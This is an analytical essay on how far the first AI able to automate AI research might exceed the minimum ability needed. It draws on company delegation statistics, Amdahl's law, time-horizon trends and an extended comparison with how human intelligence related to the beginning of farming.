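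The new kind of AI might also have much in common with language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges the discoveries behind language models as a family tree to consider where AGI would branch off. AGI would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The later it branched off, the more of today's methods it would share, and the easier it would be to combine with language models.

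### What would count as evidence

Evidence about the lagging skill would come from how far apart in time AIs reach the level needed for each part of research. A gap of many years between coding and choosing what to study would point to a large surplus. If companies kept closing such gaps by using new data to improve the weakest skill, the surplus would stay small. AI Impacts would also take the argument more seriously if history turned out to contain many overlooked jumps of this type.

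A different test could measure how much capability jumps between models, by having successive models work unattended on the same research programme. If one model gets stuck within weeks and the next runs the laboratory about as well as its staff did, developers have skipped the barely sufficient range. If each model lasts only a little longer than the one before, that would suggest the first sufficient model will be only slightly above the minimum.

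If a model's research ability leaps during training, tests of copies saved along the way should show a sharp rise over a short stretch. Ruthenis doubts that behaviour alone would reveal a weak general intelligence, and wants tools that can detect it inside the model. This makes the all-or-nothing claim hard to refute by ordinary testing.

Byrnes's forecast is easier to check. It would look less likely if language models spent a year developing a new field, building each idea on others they had invented, without new human data to learn from. It would look much more likely if a small group trained an unfamiliar kind of AI that could do what language models can't, using a thousandth of the compute that the largest language models needed in 2022.

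## The case that there is no single threshold

Both cases so far depend on one particular AI system being the first able to automate AI research. A third view is that AI will take over the research task by task, with each model doing a little more than the last, so no single system will be "the first" in a way that matters.

### A worse version is already in use

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument for this view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that does a job well, someone has usually built one that does it slightly worse. If the job is valuable and many companies are competing to do it, the slightly worse AI will already be in use. Mediocre AIs would therefore have sped up AI research before an excellent one arrived. Christiano expected the effect to show in the whole economy, and predicted that world output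 would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so a talent for either could appear abruptly as a by-product of something else. AI developers, by contrast, work directly towards useful abilities, and customers pay them for partial success.

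The argument assumes that a partly capable system is useful. Some things, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished, but an AI that can do nine-tenths of a research project is valuable as long as people are there to do the rest, as they are at the leading companies. The argument is weaker on timing. Christiano's reasoning implies that a slightly worse system comes first, but the gap could be five years or five weeks.

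### A threshold nobody would notice

Cotra argues in the Planned Obsolescence post that no company would hand its research to barely adequate AIs. This leads to a similar conclusion, because a company that has such AIs will keep using them alongside its staff, with no visible change. Cotra "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that AI had already reached adequacy, because agents can run for long periods, direct other agents and leave notes for one another.

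Even at parity, when the AIs matter more than the people, a company would have little reason to let its researchers go. Cotra expects people to still be better at many important parts of the work at that point. If so, handoff will come after parity, with better systems, and people may never identify the first model that passed the minimum.

There can still be a minimal threshold, because a company's AIs either would or wouldn't make progress without its staff, even if nobody runs the experiment. But that threshold is imprecise, since "some progress" could mean one small improvement in ten years. What counts as one system is also unclear. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, so a model could start below the threshold and later cross it without being replaced by a successor.

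The closest test so far of AI automating AI research covered a single problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Agents that can finish such a project might still get stuck choosing the next one.

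Even outsiders with access to a company's private data can find it hard to tell when the company has passed a milestone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### How far delegation has gone

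The companies' own figures show that AI is taking over work quickly but piece by piece. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues.

Anthropic introduced the second measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%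 of the work.

The rise from 1% to 26% in five months could have come from modest improvements, because a task counts towards the 26% only once AI does most of it from a high-level request. If many kinds of task were just short of that level in March, a slightly better model could have moved many of them past it at once. Claude was also grading work done by Claude, so an outside check would be useful.

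OpenAI measures effort instead. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 each. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

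People were still directing the agents, though. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, but that is weak evidence about who was doing the planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and the code for it may take thousands of lines.

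Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI is used in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI said something similar and added that agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models.

None of these companies describes a day when AI started doing the research, and it would be hard to pick one from the figures, roughly as Christiano's argument predicts.

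### Why a share of the code is not a share of progress

When AI makes code easier to produce, people use more of it, including for purposes that were not worth the trouble before. So an AI that writes 80% of the code is not necessarily 80% of the way to automating AI research.

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of important code a day. The engineer still writes those lines, but AI now adds 900 lines of testing tools, charts and minor repairs, so AI writes 90% of the code. If the 900 lines are worth as much as 20 of the engineer's, the engineer's useful output has risen by only 20%. A Redwood Research post gives a similar guess, that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive.

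Anthropic gives an example of such work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The company had long put the job off, presumably because it did not think the work was worth that much of an engineer's time.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, although it is hard to tell how much they overstate them.

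Speeding up staff does not speed up progress by the same amount either, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the boost it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that hard to believe, and guesses that staff working about five times faster would be enough to double the pace.

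Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the company's merged code, but that research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before (AP, 2026). AI can therefore take over most of a company's coding before it doubles the speed of the company's research.

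### The part that is hard to check

Most of the work delegated to AI so far has a clear test of success, such as whether the code runs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They say that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks that are easy to check. In their own trials of open-ended research, frontier agents wrote papers that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

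Their position supports part of the task-by-task view, because it implies that no single level of ability decides everything. It also makes the delegation figures harder to extrapolate. If AI has mostly taken over the easy tasks, a steep rise in delegation is not much of a guide to when it will be able to do the hard ones.

Anthropic accepts that choosing problems is still a human strength, but it doubts that this matters as much as it seems to. Paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI might also learn research taste after failing at it for a while, as it has with other skills. Both sides could be right about their own evidence. Agents might be poor at writing an original paper but still good enough to keep making the next model slightly better, which is all that barely adequate automation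 requires.

Narayanan made the broader claim in a July 2026 keynote that no milestone inside an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). This claim is about jobs across the economy, including in hospitals and courts, which change slowly whatever happens in a laboratory. It could be true even if AI research itself changed within a few weeks.

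Researchers already disagreed about how smooth the path would be before most of this delegation took place. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with the 25 people who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

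Seventeen participants described much the same sequence: AI first assists with programming, then handles parts of the research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce any number of ideas.

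Even inside the companies, people who agreed about the sequence disagreed about whether it contains a threshold. One researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected gradual change. Another thought a model would reach a "bootstrapping level" once it could judge its own answers, and that human time would then no longer limit progress.

The study is a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is, because the sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Working conditions may also partly explain the split. Company researchers had seen rapid progress at first hand, but their employers depend on investors who want to hear about it. Academics said that their field rewards scepticism.

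### When the last human task goes

The pace of research need not rise steadily even though delegation does, because people set the pace as long as the work has to pass through them.

Suppose a project takes 100 days when people do all of it. AI then takes over 90% of the work and does it instantaneously. The remaining 10 days still belong to people, so the project is only ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI's part can help. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, the whole goes faster by a factor of

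1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The table shows what happens when AI takes over the last tenth as well.

| AI's speed compared with people | Speed-up with 90% automated | Speed-up with everything automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

Automating the last human task hardly matters if AI is only twice as fast as people. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the project gets little of that speed until the last human task is automated, and then it speeds up a hundredfold. The later that happens, the larger the jump, because AI keeps getting faster at everything else in the meantime. A company could therefore hand its research over to AI smoothly for years and still see an abrupt speedup at the end.

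Anthropic has already run into a mild form of the problem. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and half-built tools than they can pursue.

AI may take over the last human task gradually. If AI works a thousand times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 10% to 5% would raise the overall speed-up from 9.9 times to about 20, and cutting it to 1% would raise it to about 91. There are signs that AI is gradually taking over judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of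 the time.

A company can give its AIs more authority faster than it can make them more capable. It might improve their judgement over several years while still requiring a person to approve every large experiment, and then drop the requirement in an afternoon. The AIs would be no more capable the next day, but the research could be much faster.

The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the project stays slow. The table treats the whole project as labour. If instead 5 of the 100 days are spent waiting for chips to finish running experiments, 10 on human decisions and 85 on work that AI does a thousand times as fast, the project becomes about 6.6 times faster than before. When AI takes over the decisions too, the speed-up rises to about 20, a threefold jump compared with the hundredfold one in the table.

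## Whether human civilisation began at the minimum of intelligence

Archaeology and genetics can partly test Bostrom's remark about humans. If people started a civilisation about as soon as they were clever enough, the first farms should have appeared soon after human intelligence did. The delay was long, but it looks much shorter on the timescale of evolution than on that of history.

### A long wait or an instant

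People lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers for most of the last 300,000 years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024). Farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

The earliest well-studied case of people taking up farming is in the Near East. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) reports that the Natufians were living in villages and harvesting wild wheat and barley by about 14,500 years ago. By 9,000 years ago, villagers at Jarmo, in what is now Iraq, were growing early domesticated varieties and processing the seeds with much the same tools that their ancestors had used on wild ones. Farming also began independently in several other regions, including northern China and the Americas.

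Supporters of the conjecture compare these dates with the roughly 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. The 12,000 years since farming began are 0.2% of that time, and even the 288,000 years that people spent without farms are less than 5%.

Critics reply that humans had brains like ours for over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so intelligence can't have been what was missing. They also point out that peoples who had no contact with one another began farming within a few thousand years of each other. By then, for instance, rising seas had cut the Americas off from Asia. A mutation for greater intelligence could not have spread to all these peoples just before they began farming. They had probably inherited the necessary mental ability from common ancestors who lived tens of thousands of years earlier.

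The critics are probably right that intelligence was not the last requirement for civilisation to be met. But how far people exceeded the minimum depends on how much their intelligence rose after they reached it, while other requirements were still unmet. If intelligence rose at a steady rate after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, 288,000 years would have added about 5% of the difference between chimpanzees and us. The margin would therefore be small even if the very first *Homo sapiens* could have farmed.

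Both the steady rate and the starting point are guesses. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago. If it could have started a simple civilisation in better conditions, then by the same arithmetic modern humans would be above the minimum by a third of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and us.

### Whether the climate held people back

Richerson and colleagues think farming was impossible until the last ice age ended. Their main evidence comes from cores drilled from the Greenland ice sheet, whose layers record past temperature and dust. During the ice age, the climate often changed sharply within a decade or two. Sediments off California show that the water temperature swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,600 years ago. Ice-age air also held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250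 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow more slowly with less carbon dioxide.

Even now, bad weather can destroy a tenth of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues infer that ice-age farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Floods and droughts as severe as those we now see once a century might have come once a decade. Communities also take a long time to work out a balanced diet based on plants, and the climate would have changed again before they had done so.

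The end of the ice age was close to a natural experiment. The cold, unstable climate returned for about 1,300 years, a period called the Younger Dryas, and the Natufians went back to wandering. When the climate stabilised again, their successors began to farm. Some archaeologists argue instead that hardship in the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to try growing crops. But the ice age had included about fifteen similar swings, as Richerson and colleagues point out, and none of them led to farming anywhere.

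*The Ant and the Grasshopper* presents a different climate theory, which links farming to the seasons and is also meant to explain why people consumed less per head after they took up farming. If farming made people poorer, intelligent foragers had good reason to avoid it, so the lack of farms is weak evidence that they couldn't farm.

The climate explanation is harder to apply to the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans may already have been living in Africa, and some records suggest that the climate stayed stable for about 10,000 years. Yet archaeologists have found no sign of farming from that time. Richerson and colleagues think it very likely that people then were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing it.

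If the missing ability was mental, it must have evolved during the ice age that followed. People would then have waited at most about 100,000 years for the ice to retreat, which is less than 2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. In that case, the climate determined when farming began, but humans were still close to the minimum intelligence when it did.

The evidence for a mental change is weak, however. It consists mostly of the simple tools people of the time left, and a small, scattered population might have left the same tools whatever its intelligence. Other climate records suggest that the earlier warm period was less stable than the Holocene. Even 10,000 years of good climate may not be enough for farming to begin. When Europeans arrived, people in most of western North America were still hunting and gathering after more than 11,000 years of Holocene climate, on land that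 in many ways resembled the Near East, and nobody thinks they lacked the intelligence to farm.

### How many people were learning from one another

Another explanation is that too few people were in contact to build up and preserve complex skills. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents the best-known model of this and uses Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as its test case.

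When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had apparently lost some of what their ancestors knew. 7,000 years ago, there was one bone tool for every three stone ones at Rocky Cape. About 3,500 years ago, bone tools disappeared from the record.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how widely. Occasionally someone surpasses the expert, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead. If *N* people are learning from one another, the average skill changes in each generation by

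−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having more people to choose from, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), so the ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | With 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
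|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | improves | improves |
| 7 | about 620 | improves | improves |
| 8 | about 1,670 | improves | declines |
| 9 | about 4,550 | declines | declines |

Henrich estimates that a given skill had about 800 learners in Tasmania. If there had been 4,000 before Tasmania was isolated, the easier skills would have kept improving afterwards, while a skill of difficulty 8 would have gone from improving to declining. This fits the record fairly well, because Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

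Because the model assumes that everyone is equally intelligent, it shows how two peoples with the same minds could end up with very different technology. It also suggests that intelligence and population size can partly substitute for each other. If cleverer learners made smaller mistakes, so that α/β fell from 9 to 8, the group could be 2.7 times smaller and still make progress. If so, the minimum intelligence for starting a civilisation depends on how many people are in contact, and there is no single minimum that humans could have barely exceeded.

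In 2009 Powell, Shennan and Thomas extended Henrich's model to many groups linked by migration. Art and complex tools became common in Europe about 45,000 years ago, much later than they first appeared in sub-Saharan Africa, but the two regions had similar population densities at those times. The researchers concluded that population size and contact between groups could explain the timing in both places without any change in the brain.

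Archaeologists dispute how well population size explains toolkits elsewhere, and parts of the Tasmanian record are also in doubt. The fish bones that seem to show Tasmanians once fished may have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich's comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is more persuasive. People there lived in a similar but colder climate, with at least twice Tasmania's population and regular contact with the mainland. They made bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, none of which the Tasmanians had.

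Population growth alone doesn't explain why farming began when it did. Richerson and colleagues argue that populations quickly grow to whatever size the land can feed, so a slow build-up over tens of thousands of years is implausible. But the ice-age climate probably limited how many people the land could feed. The climate and population explanations can therefore both be right, and neither requires people to have become more intelligent just before they began to farm.

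### Why other species never began

Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* offers an explanation of why other animals do not accumulate culture in this way. A large brain uses a lot of energy and is worth having mainly when there is plenty of useful knowledge to learn from others. But that knowledge can build up only among animals whose brains are already good at learning, so most species never begin to accumulate it.

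Henrich suggests that our ancestors escaped this trap after they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to see and pick up one another's tools. Predators forced them into larger groups, which gave them more individuals to imitate. Lasting bonds between parents meant more relatives to help raise slow-growing children. After that, more knowledge favoured larger brains, which accumulated still more knowledge. Henrich acknowledges that this account is speculative.

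If he is right, our ancestors passed at least two thresholds. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd similarly describe a first stage, lasting several hundred thousand years, in which humans evolved the capacity for cumulative culture. Large, complex societies came later. The first ancestors to accumulate culture may have been barely able to do it. Their descendants kept evolving for a very long time before farming began, so the first farmers may have had more than enough ability to farm.

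### What ancient DNA adds

Scientists can now look for signs that people kept evolving after farming began. In the largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had become steadily more common or rarer in a way that chance and population mixing could not explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, and think there were probably thousands more.

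They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a standard deviation over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and that for household income by 1.12. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 ancient people from the same part of the world, while a set of variants linked to language did not change.

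These findings count against bternarytau's argument that humans haven't had time to become cleverer since farming began. Yudkowsky's figure of almost 22,000 years was for one new mutation spreading through a population. Selection can work faster on variants that are already common, by making hundreds of them slightly more or less frequent at the same time. The first farmers could therefore have been a little less able than people today. This would be compatible with the conjecture, which is about how capable people were when civilisation began.

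A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score also corresponds to a much smaller rise in intelligence. Suppose the score accounts for 5% of the variation in test results among people today. Someone one standard deviation higher on the score would then do about 0.22 standard deviations better on the test, so the change over 10,000 years would amount to 0.17 standard deviations, or two to three IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger or smaller, since the score misses many of the variants that matter.

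It is hard to know whether selection favoured intelligence at all. Akbari and colleagues point out that tests, salaries and schools did not exist for most of the period, so something else about these variants must have helped people survive or have children. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes, which might be why they spread. The study found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* also notes that the underlying research on intelligence measures performance in a Western education system.

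The evidence that the scores themselves rose is stronger. Population mixing can produce false trends, so Akbari and colleagues repeated the schooling analysis with genetic effects measured in East Asians, and again with effects measured within families. The upward trend appeared both times. They are confident that the variants became more common, but they don't know why.

The most useful evidence about the minimum would date from before farming and come from every region where farming began. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) extends the search to five regions, using DNA from 7,244 ancient and present-day people. Going further back is harder. David Reich, whose laboratory ran the Akbari study, considers the period between 1 and 2 million years ago the most important in human evolution, but ancient DNA can't be used to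 study it (Whalen, 2026, *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*).

### One case, and it had to be a success

Even a complete record of human evolution would describe only one species that succeeded. If our ancestors had failed, nobody would be here to study them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence like ours evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did.

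This makes it harder to know whether humans reached their present ability in small steps. Perhaps small steps could never have led to a civilisation, and our ancestors made one improbable leap that took them well past the minimum. In that case, every species able to ask the question would be the product of such a leap, however rare those leaps are.

It is also hard to learn much from the fact that no other species on Earth has built a civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have driven many species extinct, including every other hominid, and have taken over the role of dominant tool-user. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and might have started a civilisation later if they had survived.

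Intelligent animals only distantly related to us provide evidence that avoids the problem, because our own existence didn't guarantee that we would find them. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains that chimpanzees are of little use here, because a clever species will usually have clever relatives. Octopuses, however, evolved good memories and the use of tools, even though their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm. Crows are also only distantly related to us, and one called Betty bent a wire into a hook to fetch food out of a tube. Evolution therefore seems able to produce fairly high intelligence without extraordinary luck.

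None of these animals has built anything like a civilisation, and a lack of intelligence may not be the only reason. Readers of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* pointed out that dolphins have no hands, and that octopuses die after mating, before they can teach their young.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude from the timing of evolution that at most one "hard step" towards intelligence has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A hard step is one so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence required several, then on the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread out fairly evenly, however unlikely each one was.

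Suppose there were seven hard steps in 4 billion years, and the last one completed human intelligence. Each of the other six had about a 0.15% chance of happening in the final 6 million years, so the chance that any of them did is under 1%. This makes a series of hard steps between apes and humans unlikely, but it allows for one, which could have carried our ancestors well past the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

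Whether we should treat the human case as typical depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Suppose a coin toss determines whether 10 people or 1,000 are created, each in a numbered room, and one of them learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who exists. This person should then consider the smaller group 100 times as likely as the larger one, because everyone in the smaller group is in the first ten rooms, compared with 1% of the larger group.

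Under the self-indication assumption, existing at all is also evidence for the larger group, again by a factor of 100. The two effects cancel, so the chances are even again. Applied to evolution, this second rule favours theories on which creatures like us are common, which makes it more likely that our ancestors took an ordinary route. The first rule gives no such support. Shulman and Bostrom apply both rules without settling which is right.

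### Where evolution and AI development differ

Even if humans had barely enough intelligence to start a civilisation when they did, the first AI able to automate AI research might be more than barely good enough to do it. This is because AI develops in a very different way, even leaving aside the larger steps between models.

Christiano's point about chimpanzees applies to early humans too, since any talent they had for farming or physics was a by-product of selection for reproduction. That talent could have exceeded what those activities required before anyone used it. A mind that evolved for hunting and keeping track of allies might have been good enough for farming long before the climate allowed it. AI developers, however, train models directly on research tasks and test each new model on them, so an AI's research ability is less likely to go unused for long. This should reduce the margin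 by which the first AI able to automate AI research exceeds the minimum ability needed.

Evolution also limited intelligence in ways that AI developers don't. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often comes with higher energy use and slower growth to maturity, and these drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Being any cleverer may not have helped a hunter-gatherer. AI companies also pay for extra ability, in chips and electricity, but they can sell it, so they have a strong reason to keep increasing it. This widens the margin above the threshold, although it affects later models more than the first one to cross it.

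The first people able to farm had to discover how to do it, whereas an AI, before it does any research, learns from a vast amount of human writing that includes much of what people know about building AI. It can therefore get by with less ability to work things out for itself, and it won't need thousands of years to build up a culture. Both effects make it more likely that the first AI able to automate AI research will be only just good enough.

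But inherited knowledge also gives an AI a head start that no early human had. If what AIs lack is the ability to keep building new ideas on top of one another, as Byrnes believes, then the first AI to gain it will already know more than any human researcher. It could therefore start far above the minimum needed to automate AI research.

Another difference is that software can be copied perfectly. In Henrich's model, if everyone copied the expert exactly, both α and β would be zero, and skill would neither decline nor improve. A thousand identical AIs would never lose what they know the way the Tasmanians apparently did, but they also couldn't progress through lucky copying mistakes. They would have to find improvements by experiment. Because they could keep every improvement, even a very low rate of discovery would add up, which lowers the ability needed to make some progress alone.

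That advantage applies only to what is stored in the model itself. AI agents working on a long project also pass on what they learn through notes and files, which other agents can misread or overlook. Their shared knowledge could deteriorate much as a craft does in a small population. This might be one way unsupervised agents could get as badly stuck as Cotra expects.

A delay would also matter more for AI than it did for humans. While the ice age kept people from farming, their intelligence had time to evolve only slightly. AI improves so fast that even a year's delay before handoff could leave the AI that takes over well above the minimum, even if the first AI able to do the job was close to it.

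### How much weight the human case can bear

I think humans probably began farming with little more intelligence than it required, because evolution had little time to add more. This assumes that early *Homo sapiens* was the first species capable of farming, and that there was no sudden leap in ability along the way. Neither is certain, and intelligence probably didn't determine when farming began.

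The human case should count for very little as evidence about AI. It is a single example, and evolution differs from AI development in large ways, some suggesting a wider margin above the minimum ability needed and others a narrower one. The size of the steps between AI models, and how unevenly those models perform on different parts of research, are much better guides to that margin. Evidence that *Homo erectus* could have farmed would be a good reason to doubt Bostrom's remark about humans, but hardly any reason to expect the first AI researcher to be more capable.

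## How large the margin looks from present models

AI companies release new frontier models every few months, so the margin of the first one that can automate AI research depends partly on how much models improve between releases. It also depends on how unevenly AI's skills develop. There is now some data on both.

### The step from one model to the next

The most widely used measure of progress between models is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs an AI agent on each task several times. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

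A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model may finish it in minutes. The model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

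From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The new estimates put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the speedup came from the choice of tasks, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new estimates, points out that a separate index of AI ability also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

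These figures give a rough size for the margin, assuming the minimal threshold corresponds to a particular horizon, though nobody knows which. If the horizon doubles every three months and a new model arrives every three months, each model has twice the horizon of the last, so the first one past the threshold exceeds it by at most a factor of two. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between that model and the one before it on a logarithmic scale, the typical overshoot is half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4 (√2).

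With one model a year, the horizon would double four times between models. The first model able to automate AI research could have a horizon up to 16 times the threshold, and would typically have one 4 times the threshold. In general, if models arrive *g* months apart and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the first able model's horizon is at most 2^(*g*/*d*) times the threshold and typically 2^(*g*/(2*d*)) times.

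| Time between models | Doubling every 3 months: largest (typical) overshoot | Doubling every 7 months: largest (typical) overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times (1.4) | 1.3 times (1.2) |
| 6 months | 4 times (2) | 1.8 times (1.3) |
| 12 months | 16 times (4) | 3.3 times (1.8) |

The steps of 2025 were near the top of the table. Among the models that METR re-estimated, the record time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, which are steps of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 times. Two companies set these records, which kept the steps smaller than either company's own would have been. Competition should also narrow the margin for the first AI able to automate AI research, because that AI will be the first from any company.

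A factor of 1.4 in task length may not be a small difference in research ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has an even scale, so the same increase can mean different gains in ability at different points. For example, going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might change little, while going from one month to two might let an AI finish a project it would otherwise get stuck on.

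One way around this problem is to measure the margin in time. On any scale, the first model able to automate AI research can exceed the threshold by no more than the progress made since the previous model. If models arrive every three months, the margin is at most three months of progress, and six weeks on average. How much six weeks of progress improves a model's ability to do research is still an open question.

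### A second measure, and a faster pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a broader check of skills by combining scores on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra.

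Those 5 points equal a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, so a step of that size would typically overshoot by about two months of progress. A horizon that doubles every three months would grow by a factor of 2.7 over the same period, so the typical overshoot would be a factor of about 1.6. The two measures roughly agree.

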